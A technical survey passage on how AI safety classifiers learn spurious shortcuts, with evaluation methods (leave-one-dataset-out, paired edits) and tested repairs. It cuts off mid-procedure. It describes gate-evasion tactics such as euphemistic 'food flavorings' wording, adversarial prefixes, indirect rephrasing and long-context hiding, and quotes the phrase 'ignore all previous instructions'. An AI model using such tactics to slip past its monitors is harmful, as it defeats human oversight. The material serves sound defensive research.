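# Making safety gates rely on task-relevant features instead of spurious shortcuts

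## What a safety gate is and how it learns shortcuts

A safety gate is a classifier that reads a prompt to a language model, or the model's answer, and allows it, blocks it or sends it for further review. Gates are also called guards, guardrails, filters or moderation models. Companies use them because a model trained to refuse harmful requests does not refuse all of them. Gates learn from labelled examples, and in any set of examples some features, such as a trigger word, a stock phrase or the layout of one dataset, correlate with the harmful label without making a text harmful. A gate that relies on such a feature has learned a shortcut. Much of the work on shortcuts borrows from causal inference, the part of statistics that studies what would happen if one thing changed and everything else stayed the same. The practical concern behind this work is whether a gate that no longer relies on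 shortcuts also withstands deliberate attempts to get past it.

### Where a gate sits and what it returns

An input gate checks a prompt before it reaches the model. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a family of input gates that return a verdict (safe or unsafe), a policy category and a confidence for that category. The surrounding application, not the gate, acts on these outputs. For example, it may block a request that the gate classifies as cyber abuse with high confidence, but send a request for professional advice to a human reviewer when confidence is low.

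An output gate that reads only the model's answer can miss harm that is clear only from the prompt. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at the AI developer Anthropic report that attackers exploited this weakness by having the model refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", which looks innocent to anyone who has not read the prompt. They replaced the gate with one that reads the answer together with the prompt while the model is still writing. Blocking does not always mean a refusal. When a biology gate fires on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, the request goes to a less capable model, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

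Many gates are language models fine-tuned to output a verdict. Others are probes, small classifiers that read the internal activations of the model they protect. Probes need very little extra computation because the model already produces those activations.

### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Most gates compute a score s(x) for a text x, usually between 0 and 1, and block the text when s(x) exceeds a threshold τ. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the gate blocks, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful texts that it lets through. Many papers report recall, which is one minus the false negative rate. Lowering τ makes the gate block more harmful and harmless texts, so the false negative rate falls and the false positive rate rises.

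Because harmful requests are rare, even a gate with a low false positive rate can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. If 100 requests in a million are harmful, a gate with a false positive rate of 1% and a false negative rate of 10% blocks 90 of them, along with about 10,000 harmless requests. Developers therefore set τ to keep false positives low. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated an early version of their gate to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind chose τ by minimizing a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 on false alarms in ordinary traffic, 5 on misses, and 2 on false alarms for harmless security questions that resemble attacks.

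Anthropic made the opposite choice with Fable 5. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the company blocks even though it knows they are probably harmless, so that it misses fewer harmful ones. The balance between these errors varies considerably from gate to gate. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark that compares 18 gates, describes PolyGuard-8B as one of the balanced ones, but that gate still misses 9.58% of harmful prompts and blocks 9.11% of harmless ones.

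A developer can also set two thresholds. The gate then allows requests that score below the lower one, blocks those that score above the higher one, and sends the rest to a slower, better classifier. Kramár and colleagues got a lower error from such a cascade than from either the probe or the large model alone, though with wide error bars. The cascade used the large model on only 8% of requests.

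Changing the threshold τ cannot fix a bad ranking. If a gate gives a teacher's question a higher score than a criminal's request, every τ that lets the question through also lets the request through. To fix the ranking, the developer has to change what the score depends on.

### Why ordinary training picks up shortcuts

The ordinary way to train a gate is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which Kramár and colleagues use for their probes. Given n labelled texts, with yᵢ = 1 for harmful and yᵢ = 0 for harmless, ERM looks for the function f that minimizes the average loss (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ). The loss ℓ penalizes wrong predictions, and the usual choice, cross-entropy, penalizes confident mistakes most. The formula doesn't include the reason for a label, so training favors any feature that lowers the average loss, even if it has nothing to do with harm.

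Suppose that the word "malware" occurs in the training data only in harmful prompts. The simplest kind of gate, a logistic regression, adds up a weight for each word and turns the sum into a probability of harm. The slope of the total loss with respect to the weight on "malware" is the sum of (pᵢ − yᵢ) over the prompts that contain the word, where pᵢ is the probability the gate currently assigns and yᵢ is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one. All of these prompts are harmful, so every term is negative and each training step raises the weight. As pᵢ approaches 1, these prompts' terms shrink towards zero in the slope for every weight, so the gate soon learns little more from them about what makes them harmful, such as the request for a working tool.

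A gate that relies on the word "malware" makes both kinds of error. It blocks a teacher preparing a class who asks how malware spreads through a school network. But it allows a request for a program that would secretly run on an ex-partner's laptop and send back whatever she types, because that request never uses the word.

A large neural network is harder to analyse than a logistic regression and has, if anything, more ways to go wrong. Bell and Wang (2024) write in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* that infinitely many functions fit a training set perfectly, and developers have only limited control over which one the optimizer finds. Their standard example is an image classifier that tells cows from camels by the background, because people photograph cows on grass and camels in the desert.

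Unlike a shortcut, a task-relevant feature is the property of the text that should determine the gate's decision under its policy. Anthropic's public policy for Fable 5 prohibits developing, modifying or debugging malware, but classes malware reverse engineering, education and professional certification as benign. The word "malware" can appear in both prohibited and benign requests, so the task-relevant feature is the kind of help the user wants.

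Gates in use make both errors. In 2026, SC Media, citing The Register, reported complaints from Claude Opus 4.7 users whose cybersecurity lab material had set off its gate. Complaints don't show which feature was responsible, but controlled tests give better evidence. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested several gates on harmless prompts containing one, two or three words typical of prompt injection (hidden instructions meant to hijack a model). Granite's false positive rate rose from 1.77% with one such word to 10.62% with three, and WildGuard's rose from 0.88% to 2.65%. Two other gates raised no false alarms, so the weakness is common but not inevitable.

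*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) tested how wording affects the number of harmful requests that gates miss. It phrased each of 647 harmful requests in an indirect, a direct and a blunt way, keeping the intent the same. At thresholds that gave a 1% false positive rate on WildChat, Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the blunt versions but only 15% of the indirect ones. Qwen3Guard fell from 99% to 40%, and gpt-oss-safeguard, the steadiest of the four text gates, fell from 76% to 59%. Probes on the target model's activations showed a similar drop, so monitoring the model's internals did not avoid the problem.

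Some shortcuts come from how people build the training data. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, found that in WildGuard's training set the safe prompts tend to be questions and the harmful ones commands. The five tokens most closely tied to the safe label are the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can". To try to remove the shortcut, they shuffled the words of each test prompt, which destroys the meaning but keeps the keywords, then scored the shuffled text and subtracted that score from the original one. Subtracting the full effect of harm-associated words raised precision (the share of blocked prompts that really are harmful) from 69.2% to 75.0%, but lowered recall from 93.6% to 86.3%. The gate had relied on the keywords for some of its correct verdicts as well as some of its wrong ones, and removing their effect did not teach it to understand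 intent.

### The causal vocabulary

A causal graph has a dot for each variable and an arrow from each cause to whatever it directly influences. In Bell and Wang's example, the phase of the moon influences both the size of the tide and the brightness of the night, so the two are correlated, even though changing the tide would not change the brightness. The moon's phase is a confounder, a common cause that creates a misleading association between its effects. Changing the tide directly would be an intervention, which means setting a variable regardless of what usually determines it and observing what follows.

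For a gate, the graph needs four dots: the source of a training example, its formatting, the request it contains, and its label. An arrow runs from the request to the label, and this is the relationship the gate should learn. Arrows also run from the source to the other three dots because, as *HaloGuard 1.0* notes, a collected dataset carries the phrasing, content mix and labelling policy of its source. No arrow runs from formatting to label, but the two are still associated because the source affects both.

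A hypothetical example shows how strong the association can get. Half the training prompts come from a collection of attack attempts, in which 90% are harmful and 80% follow a numbered template. The other half come from chat logs, in which 10% are harmful and 10% follow the template. Within each source, the template is unrelated to harm. In the pooled data, however, 81% of prompts with the template are harmful, compared with 25% of those without it, and a gate trained with ERM will use the difference. An intervention reveals the mistake, because putting an ordinary chat message into the template does not make it more dangerous. The association may vanish or reverse in deployment, where prompts no longer come from those two sources in those proportions.

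*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) describes selection as another cause of such an association, besides confounding. Under selection, an example enters the dataset only if it meets some condition that depends on both the feature and the label. For instance, a team that keeps only those harmful prompts that a model failed to refuse will collect mostly mild ones, so mildness will be associated with harm in its data.

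The remaining term, counterfactual, concerns one particular prompt, whereas an intervention concerns what happens across many prompts when someone sets a variable. Veitch and colleagues write X(z) for the text that would have existed had the feature Z taken the value z, with all else unchanged. Nobody observes X(z) for two values of z at once, but a person can write a fairly close approximation of the missing text. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020) frames the resulting test for a single word as how likely the label would be to change if another word replaced it. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (2020) similarly treats "boring" as a word that determines a label, all else being equal, and "free" as one that does not.

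In this test, changing a task-relevant feature can change the correct label, whereas changing a shortcut changes the gate's verdict but not the correct label.

### Spurious for which policy?

In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal. Machine learning researchers use the word "spurious" more loosely. Bell and Wang reviewed 65 papers and found that very few relied on a causal definition. Most called a correlation spurious because it was irrelevant to the task, failed on new data, was not what a human would use, or caused social harm. Causality alone would be a poor guide to what a model should use. For example, the amount of light at night does not cause the tide but could predict it well. Veitch and colleagues say the analyst must judge, for each application, whether a dependence is spurious.

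A gate's policy determines whether a feature is task-relevant or a shortcut. An opening apology and a statement that the assistant cannot help are decisive for a gate that detects refusals but irrelevant for one that judges harm, since a model can apologize and then supply harmful instructions. Even so, *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) found that such phrases shift harm verdicts, and that this effect overlaps only partly with what the same gates predict about refusal.

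So nobody can list a gate's shortcuts without first writing down its policy, and a blocked harmless request does not prove that a shortcut exists. The gate may have blocked the teacher because of a word, or because its developer chose a wide safety margin. The benchmark's label may also be wrong. *GLiGuard* (2026), a report on another gate, reviews that gate's false positives and finds a good number whose "safe" label is disputable. Changing the word while keeping the request the same tests whether the word caused the block.

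### Three goals that come apart

People who remove shortcuts hope for fewer false alarms on harmless text, accuracy under distribution shift, and resistance to attackers. A distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the data the gate receives in use, such as longer prompts or a new group of users, that nobody chose in order to defeat the gate. False alarm rates and accuracy on new data are averages over many texts, while an attacker deliberately looks for wordings that get through and needs only one. If a gate catches 99% of the rewrites of a harmful request, and its errors on different rewrites are independent, someone who tries 100 rewrites gets at least one through with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

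Training a gate to raise fewer false alarms can make it miss more harmful requests. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on 450 harmful requests and ordinary chat prompts. The tuned gate wrongly flagged 13.7% of XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that contain alarming words (such as how to kill a Python process), and caught 42% of the held-out indirect requests that the protected model would answer. Karne then added 1,350 harmless prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark of safe requests that look harmful. False alarms on XSTest fell to 9.6%, but recall on the indirect requests fell to 4%, far below the gate's 24% before any fine-tuning. The OR-Bench prompts are worded indirectly and all labeled safe, so the gate learned to treat indirect wording as safe. Karne concludes that any style of wording that appears under only one label becomes a shortcut, even in data that a developer adds as a remedy.

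Success under distribution shift does not carry over to attacks either. Kramár and colleagues trained a probe on short prompts, and it missed 87.9% of attacks inside very long ones. Training on long prompts as well cut that to 1.3%. But the miss rate fell only from 43% to 36% on harmful requests that another model had disguised as stories, and it rose slightly, from 2.4% to 3.3%, on known jailbreaks (prompts that circumvent safeguards). The miss rate on disguised requests would probably be higher against an adaptive attacker, who knows or tests the defence and keeps trying, because the attacking model wrote each story in a single attempt, without feedback from the gate.

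Blocking an attack, in turn, can bring the false alarms back. In June 2026 researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's gates, and Anthropic trained a new classifier that stops that technique in over 99% of cases. The same classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. The 99% also refers to one known technique, and people whose technique stops working tend to look for another. (The limiting case is a gate that blocks everything. No attacker beats it, and no one can use it.)

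The goals are somewhat connected. If a gate tends to classify questions as safe, an attacker who knows this can phrase a harmful request as a question. Removing that shortcut prevents this attack, but developers can only measure how many others still work by attacking the gate.

### What an adversarial prefix is

An adversarial prefix is text placed before content to change the gate's verdict without changing the content itself. Given content x that the gate blocks, the attacker looks for a prefix p such that the gate allows p + x, the two joined together. The prefix may be a readable sentence, a page of filler or a string of characters that is meaningless to a person.

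This definition requires the content to stay the same because a prefix can change what the user is asking for. For example, putting "I received this threat, whom should I report it to?" in front of a threatening message changes the correct verdict as well as the gate's. A good gate should respond to this kind of context. A prefix counts as adversarial when the harmful request behind it is still there for the model to answer.

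Text placed before a request can also make a gate flag the request when it is harmless. *GLiGuard* reports that an opening like "ignore all previous instructions" triggers its gate whether or not anything harmful follows. Preceding text can mislead a gate even when nobody chose it for that purpose. In some of the long prompts that defeated the probe of Kramár and colleagues, whole code repositories came before the harmful request. An attacker would choose the code for its effect on the gate and keep trying other code until the request got through.

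## Finding shortcuts by holding out whole data sources

A gate that has learned the style of its training sources instead of what makes a text harmful does well on any test drawn from the same sources. Developers usually use such tests, so they don't notice the shortcut. They can expose it by leaving one whole source out of the training data and testing the gate on that source.

### The procedure

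In ordinary five-fold cross-validation, a developer shuffles all the data, splits it into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats until every part has served as the test. Each part contains examples from every dataset. If one dataset consists of harmless office emails, a gate that treats anything resembling an office email as harmless will correctly classify the emails in the test part.

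Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation (LODO) divides the data by source instead. With K datasets, the developer

1. trains a gate on all the datasets except one,
2. scores every example in the dataset left out,
3. repeats this until each dataset has been the one left out, which takes K separate gates, and
4. compares the results with those of cross-validation.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, applied this procedure to linear probes that detect malicious prompts. A language model represents each token at each layer as a list of numbers called its hidden state. Fomin took the hidden state h at the last token of the user's message, which has 4,096 numbers in the final layer of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, and computed a score s(x) = σ(w·h + b), where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training changes only the weights w and the constant b, not the language model.

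The main measure is AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful text scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. Suppose two harmful texts score 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.1. Of the four harmful-harmless pairs, only 0.4 and 0.6 are in the wrong order, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. AUC needs no threshold because it measures only how well the gate ranks texts.

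### The gap between the two tests

Fomin's benchmark has 18 datasets and about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them harmful. The harmful ones include plain requests for dangerous help, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract a secret password. For the held-out tests, Fomin merged one very small dataset into a similar one, which left 17. Six of these contain only harmful prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so in these eleven a gate can label every prompt correctly just by recognizing the dataset. In Mosscap, for instance, every prompt is harmful and has the same system prompt about the same password.

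For Llama-3.1-8B, AUC was 0.996 under cross-validation and 0.912 under LODO, so the chance of ranking a pair wrongly rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. The AUC gap was 8.4 points for this model, 8.0 for Gemma-3-27B, 15.4 for Qwen-3.5-4B and 16.5 for Qwen-3.5-2B, although all four had a cross-validation AUC above 0.99. Llama-3.3-70B had a LODO AUC of 0.910, about the same as the 8B version, so a larger model did not help much.

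The table shows the Llama-3.1-8B probe's accuracy on each dataset when Fomin left that dataset out of training. The last column shows its accuracy on the dataset's official test split, if there is one, when training included that dataset. Accuracy is the share of prompts caught for datasets with only harmful prompts, and one minus the false positive rate for datasets with only harmless prompts.

| Dataset | Contents | Harmful | Accuracy, dataset left out | Accuracy, dataset in training |
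|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA | Instructions hidden in emails, code and tables | 95% | 63.1% | |
| Deepset | Prompt injections and ordinary prompts | 37% | 77.7% | 80.2% |
| Jayavibhav | Jailbreaks, hijacked instructions | 50% | 69.1% | 94.5% |
| Qualifire | Jailbreaks, role-play | 40% | 77.8% | 95.8% |
| SafeGuard | Manipulated context | 30% | 96.7% | 97.9% |
| WildJailbreak | Role-play jailbreaks | 91% | 78.6% | |
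| AdvBench | Direct harmful requests | 100% | 90.8% | |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests, some with context | 100% | 42.8% | |
| InjecAgent | Instructions hidden in tool responses | 100% | 98.9% | |
| LLMail | Injections in emails | 100% | 71.4% | |
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 100% | 79.4% | 99.5% |
| Yanismiraoui | Multilingual jailbreaks | 100% | 55.8% | |
| 10k Prompts | Varied prompts | 0% | 92.4% | |
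| Dolly | Instructions | 0% | 99.6% | |
| Enron | Office emails | 0% | 82.6% | 99.2% |
| OpenOrca | Instructions | 0% | 98.0% | |
| SoftAge | Prompt-engineering examples | 0% | 95.1% | |

The Enron row looks very much like a shortcut. With Enron in the training data, the probe flags 0.8% of these harmless emails, and without it 17.4%. The other two email datasets, BIPIA and LLMail, consist almost entirely of attacks, so a probe that has never seen Enron has good reason to associate emails with harm. (The two columns use different samples of each dataset, so small differences between them mean little.)

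Other rows are harder to explain. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain plain harmful requests, but the probe caught 90.8% of one and 42.8% of the other. Results also vary by model. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of InjecAgent, while the one on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none of it. A developer can therefore infer little from a good average about how a gate will do on the next source.

On five datasets that contain both labels, Fomin still found accuracy 12.5 points lower under LODO than in cross-validation, so the single-label datasets do not produce the whole gap. Including BIPIA, which is nearly all harmful, would raise the difference to 41.1 points.

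LODO can also be too lenient when a similar dataset stays in training, so Fomin also left out whole categories. When AdvBench and HarmBench were both left out of training, accuracy on the two fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. Duplicates have a similar effect. About a tenth of the benchmark consists of harmless prompts that appear in more than one dataset, and Fomin expects that removing them would widen the gap.

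### Pooled scores and thresholds

The figure of 0.912 comes from ranking the scores of 17 differently trained probes together. A score of 0.3 from one probe may be equivalent to 0.6 from another, so a harmful prompt can rank below a harmless one even though each probe ranks its own dataset correctly. *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) warns that this kind of pooling biases AUC downwards.

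Leaving out Mosscap also changes the label balance. It lowers the harmful share of the training data from 47% to about 41%, which would lower scores for the prompts that should score high. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024) measured this kind of effect in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*. On random data, where a fair test gives an AUC of 0.5, logistic regression averaged 0.23 when they left out one example at a time. However, they studied single examples and small groups, not whole datasets, and Fomin's training gives both labels equal total weight, which should cancel much of the shift.

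A cleaner check is to compute AUC within each held-out dataset that has both labels, so that all the scores come from the same probe. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) did this in a larger version of the experiment, with 29 datasets, 168,440 prompts and five kinds of probe. Their linear probe had an AUC of 0.998 in cross-validation and averaged 0.814 over seven held-out datasets. Pooling the scores lowered this only slightly, to 0.796, so most of the drop did not come from pooling. Pooling had a much larger effect on one of the nonlinear probes, lowering its AUC from 0.844 to 0.747.

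The results depended more on the held-out dataset than on the probe. Each of the five probes wrongly flagged more than 97% of APIGen-MT, a set of harmless conversations in which an assistant uses tools.

A gate also needs a threshold, and thresholds transfer poorly between datasets. The best one for Fomin's probe ranged from 0.01 on BIPIA and Deepset to 0.73 on Jayavibhav. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) likewise found that a threshold set on one dataset did not suit another. Its probes also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful.

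Even with the threshold set correctly, a gate with a respectable AUC can perform poorly. In *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026), a Llama probe had a held-out AUC of 0.917 on WildJailbreak but caught only 18.0% of the jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate. AUC averages performance over all thresholds, but a gate in use has to work at the few that keep false alarms rare.

Ready-made gates from companies and research groups also perform unevenly across sources. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) ran three of them on 13 datasets and found average accuracies between 0.58 and 0.69, with 46% to 59% of harmful inputs getting through. Part of this may be a policy mismatch, since a gate built to catch dangerous content isn't necessarily meant to flag a hidden instruction in an email. Fomin saw the same unevenness in Llama Guard, which caught 97.4% of harmful requests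 but 28.9% of jailbreaks. Of two specialized injection detectors, one caught none of the harmful requests, and the other caught nearly every attack but also flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts.

### Measuring how much a feature depends on one dataset

The gap shows that some features fail to carry over to new sources, but not which ones. The 4,096 numbers in a hidden state are hard to interpret one by one, so Fomin used a sparse autoencoder. This second network rewrites the hidden state as a list of 131,072 features, about 47 of which are active on a typical token. Many of the features correspond to something a person can recognize, such as toxic role-play or garbled characters.

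Fomin trained a probe on these features and compared each feature's weight with and without each dataset. If wⱼ is the weight of feature j when all the datasets are present, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ its weight when dataset i is missing, then the feature's retention is

rⱼ = minᵢ ( wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ ).

In a made-up example with three datasets, one feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe and weights of 1.9, 2.1 and 0.3 when each dataset in turn is left out. The ratios to the full weight are 0.95, 1.05 and 0.15. The feature's retention is the smallest of these, 0.15, because almost all of its weight came from the third dataset. Another feature has a full weight of 1.5 and held-out weights of 1.4, 1.6 and 1.35, so its retention is 0.90. The formula takes the minimum because a single dataset is enough to give a shortcut a large weight. A negative ratio means that the feature counts towards harm when the dataset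 is included and against it when the dataset is left out.

Fomin classed a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By that rule, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features (28%) were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B, and 22 of 50 (44%) were on Gemma-3-27B. The share depends strongly on the cutoff, and on Llama it would fall to 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and rise to 56% with 0.7.

Eight of the 14 features were active at fairly similar rates on harmful and harmless prompts. The other six were active at least one and a half times as often on harmful ones, so they would have passed a simple check for whether a feature separates the two classes. One of these six kept only 3% of its weight when Jayavibhav was removed.

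A feature with low retention may still be relevant to harm. Six of the low-retention features depend on Mosscap, the main source of password-extraction attempts. Without Mosscap, a feature that detects these attempts would lose its weight, and so would a feature that detects Mosscap's standard system prompt. The formula would give both features low retention, so someone has to read the texts that activate each feature and compare them with the policy.

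Fomin also uses retention to explain individual verdicts. A feature's contribution to a score is normally its activation times its weight. Multiplying this by retention ranks dataset-dependent features lower. This changed the top 20 features for 98.1% of 1,000 prompts, but nobody has yet tested whether people find the new explanations more useful.

### A classifier that names the source

A gate can use a prompt's source as a shortcut only if its input contains information about that source. To test whether it does, Fomin trained a classifier to predict which dataset a prompt came from instead of whether it was harmful. The classifier was right 96.6% of the time on the autoencoder features and 89.1% on the raw hidden states, compared with 5.6% for guessing among the 18 datasets.

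A probe can also tell apart sources that differ less obviously than an attack collection and an email archive. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) found that a linear probe can distinguish collections of ordinary chatbot conversations well above chance, using only what the users wrote.

Fomin compared directions in the space of hidden states to check whether the gate uses the data source, since a source can be easy to detect without being used. The 16 directions most useful for identifying the dataset contain 9.2% of the norm of the harm probe's weights, while 16 random directions would contain about 0.4%. So the harm probe and the source classifier rely partly on the same information.

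### Seven attempted repairs

If the source misleads the gate, an obvious remedy is to hide the source or reduce its influence. Fomin tried seven ways to do this, six on Llama-3.1-8B and the last on Gemma-3-27B. The effects are percentage-point changes in overall accuracy on held-out datasets.

| Repair | What it does | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Domain-adversarial training | Trains a representation from which a second classifier cannot name the dataset | +0.4 |
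| Subspace projection | Deletes the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Inverse-frequency weighting | Gives examples from small datasets more weight | −1.0 |
| Inverse-square-root weighting | Does the same more gently | −0.5 |
| Category weighting | Balances the types of attack instead of the datasets | −0.8 |
| Class balancing | Balances harmful and harmless examples, within each dataset or overall | 0.0 or −0.1 |
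| Shortcut zeroing | Sets the 22 low-retention features to zero | +0.7 |

None of these methods comes near closing the gap. Class balancing had little room to help, because the original training already balanced the labels. Fomin tuned the methods reasonably but not exhaustively, and does not rule out better settings, particularly for domain-adversarial training. That method's average gain was small, but it gained about 13 points on BIPIA and lost about 9 on Mosscap.

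The word "adversarial" in that method's name refers to training two parts of the same system against each other, not to attackers. One part predicts the source dataset from the representation, and training changes the representation so that this prediction fails while harm can still be predicted. Training doesn't include a search for prompts that would get past the gate, so the method offers no defence against people who look for them.

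Of the methods that failed, subspace projection is the most informative. It replaces each hidden state h with h − UUᵀh, where the columns of U are the 16 orthonormal source directions, and trains the harm probe on the result. This lowered accuracy by 1.75 points. Deleting 16 random directions lowered it by only 0.02 points on average, so the loss came from deleting the source directions in particular.

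The causal graph from the previous section suggests that this happens because the source influences the request as well as the formatting. The attacks themselves are part of what distinguishes an attack collection from a set of ordinary instructions, so deleting everything that identifies the source also deletes some information about the attacks. This is hard to avoid with eleven single-label datasets, since a classifier that separates those sources also separates much of the harmful text from the harmless.

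Averages obscure how much the projection's effect varied between datasets. Accuracy on LLMail rose by 21.4 points, which suggests that source information had been misleading the probe there, but accuracy on InjecAgent fell by 34.4 points. Fomin describes these results as consistent with an overlap between source and harm signals, but not as proof that the two are causally entangled.

Fomin did not test two remedies from causal inference, invariant risk minimization and back-door adjustment. Invariant risk minimization looks for a representation on which the same classifier is best in every source. Back-door adjustment holds the source fixed while predicting and then averages over sources. Both use the source labels differently from the methods in the table, so we can't infer from the seven failures whether either would work.

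### Do shortcuts cause the gap?

Fomin removed the 14 shortcut features to test whether they make the Llama probe fail on new datasets. Average AUC over the held-out datasets with both labels barely changed, from 0.867 to 0.866, although it rose by 2.8 points on Deepset and fell by 2.4 on Jayavibhav. Fomin therefore does not claim that shortcuts cause the performance gap on new datasets.

The result also doesn't show that the shortcuts are harmless. Fomin attributes it to other features that carry the same information and take over when these 14 are removed. There are enough candidates for this, since 86 of the 200 most heavily weighted features (43%) have low retention and the experiment removed only 14.

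But at least part of the gap could have other causes. The held-out dataset may contain a kind of attack that appears nowhere in the training data, or its creators may have defined "harmful" differently. A gate that used no shortcuts would still lose accuracy in either case. LODO measures only the total loss, not how much each cause contributes.

The drop in accuracy on held-out datasets cannot establish David and colleagues' conclusion that their probes learn a mixture of the user's intent and the surface traits of datasets, though the conclusion may well be true. Experiments that change the text itself are better suited to the question. In *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), such experiments suggested that probes learn trigger words and instruction-like phrasing.

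Some improvement is possible without settling the cause. David and Fomin added a short instruction after the user's message, asking the model to classify the input, and read the hidden state at the end of that instruction. Held-out AUC rose by up to about 4 points on average. Asking the model to choose between "A" and "B" raised AUC about as much as asking it to choose between "malicious" and "benign". At a 1% false positive rate, however, "malicious" and "benign" raised the share of attacks caught on Llama by 19.6 points, while "A" and "B" lowered it by 8.4. David and Fomin say the method improves ranking but do not claim that it removes the gap.

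### Held-out data and attackers

LODO tests a gate on unseen text, but the people who wrote that text were not trying to get past the gate, even when the dataset is full of attacks. LLMail, for example, comes from an adaptive prompt injection contest whose contestants were attacking the contest's own system, not Fomin's probe. Their prompts were fixed before the probe existed, so they don't adapt to its verdicts.

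Fomin says that a gate with a small gap may still be vulnerable to attacks designed to evade it, and that developers need to test for these separately. The Llama probe missed 1.1% of InjecAgent attacks, which hardly affects its average, but an adaptive attacker needs only one attack that gets through.

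## Finding shortcuts by changing one feature at a time

To find out whether a gate uses a particular word, a developer has to change that word and see whether the score changes, because leaving out a data source cannot show this.

### Why a correlation is not enough

Suppose a gate blocks 70% of the prompts that contain "password" and 5% of the rest. The gate may be reacting to the word itself, or to harmful requests that often contain it, since people who want to break into someone's account tend to write "password". A gate that based its decisions only on what was requested could therefore produce the same figures.

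Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, set out this problem for reward models, which score how good a language model's answer is. Let W be 1 for texts that have a feature and 0 for texts that lack it, and let E stand for an average. The simple comparison is

E[s(X) | W = 1] − E[s(X) | W = 0],

which compares different texts. The effect of the feature is

E[s(X(1)) − s(X(0))],

where X(1) and X(0) are versions of the same text with and without it. On several leading reward models, the simple comparison gave a much larger effect for the length of an answer than their causal estimate did. Some of the preference for long answers that people attribute to reward models may therefore come from the way they measured it.

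### The paired edit

A paired edit approximates X(1) and X(0) for real texts. The developer changes only the suspected feature, checks that the correct label has not changed, and computes Δ = s(x′) − s(x), where x is the original text and x′ is the edited one. The average Δ over many pairs estimates how much the gate relies on the feature.

Take an invented gate that seems to dislike the word "exploit". All three prompts below are harmless before and after the edit.

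| Original prompt | Replacement for "exploit" | Score before | Score after | Δ | Δ for a control edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do historians exploit parish records? | use | 0.82 | 0.34 | −0.48 | −0.03 ("parish" to "census") |
| How do gulls exploit fishing boats? | follow | 0.64 | 0.40 | −0.24 | +0.01 ("gulls" to "terns") |
| Can small shops exploit the holiday rush? | enjoy | 0.71 | 0.65 | −0.06 | −0.04 ("shops" to "cafes") |

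The average shift is (−0.48 − 0.24 − 0.06) / 3 = −0.26. With a threshold of 0.5, the gate would now allow the first two prompts but still block the third.

The control edits also replace one word, but not the suspected one. They are needed because some gates change their scores after any rewording. Here the controls average −0.02, so about −0.24 of the shift is due to "exploit". A paired t-test divides the average shift by its standard error, which is 0.12 here, and gives −2.1. With only three pairs, chance could easily produce that result.

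When a language model edits a text to change one feature, it often changes others too. Reber and colleagues added typos to film reviews that started with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite the reviews to start with a consonant. GPT-4o also corrected the typos. In one example, the reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which could be mistaken for an effect of the opening letter. When GPT-4o rewrote the new version to start with a vowel again, the reward stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites correctly gives an effect of zero, because neither has typos.

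This double rewriting works if the unwanted changes are equally likely in both directions and their effect on the score simply adds to the feature's effect. The first condition could fail for a gate, because a language model trained to be safe might soften a harmful prompt when asked to make it blunt but not when asked to make it polite.

Existing data can help show whether a word should affect the label at all, without editing any text. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* matches each sentence that contains a word with a similar sentence that does not, and compares their labels. "It's refreshing to see a movie that" comes from a positive review and "it's rare to see a movie that" from a negative one, which suggests that "refreshing" matters. A sentence praising Spielberg's direction is matched with one praising Kevin's, and both are positive, so the name does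 not matter. The method is less reliable for words that have no close match.

### UNMASK

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate the search for shortcuts and the paired test. Their procedure has six steps.

1. GPT-4o reads batches of training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns. For each one it writes a line of code that returns true or false for any text.
2. A second model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code matches the description, and the program merges near-duplicates.
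3. A statistical test keeps patterns that go with one label. The odds of that label must be at least 1.5 times as high when the pattern is present, both in 70% of the texts and again in the other 30%. The ten best patterns go on.
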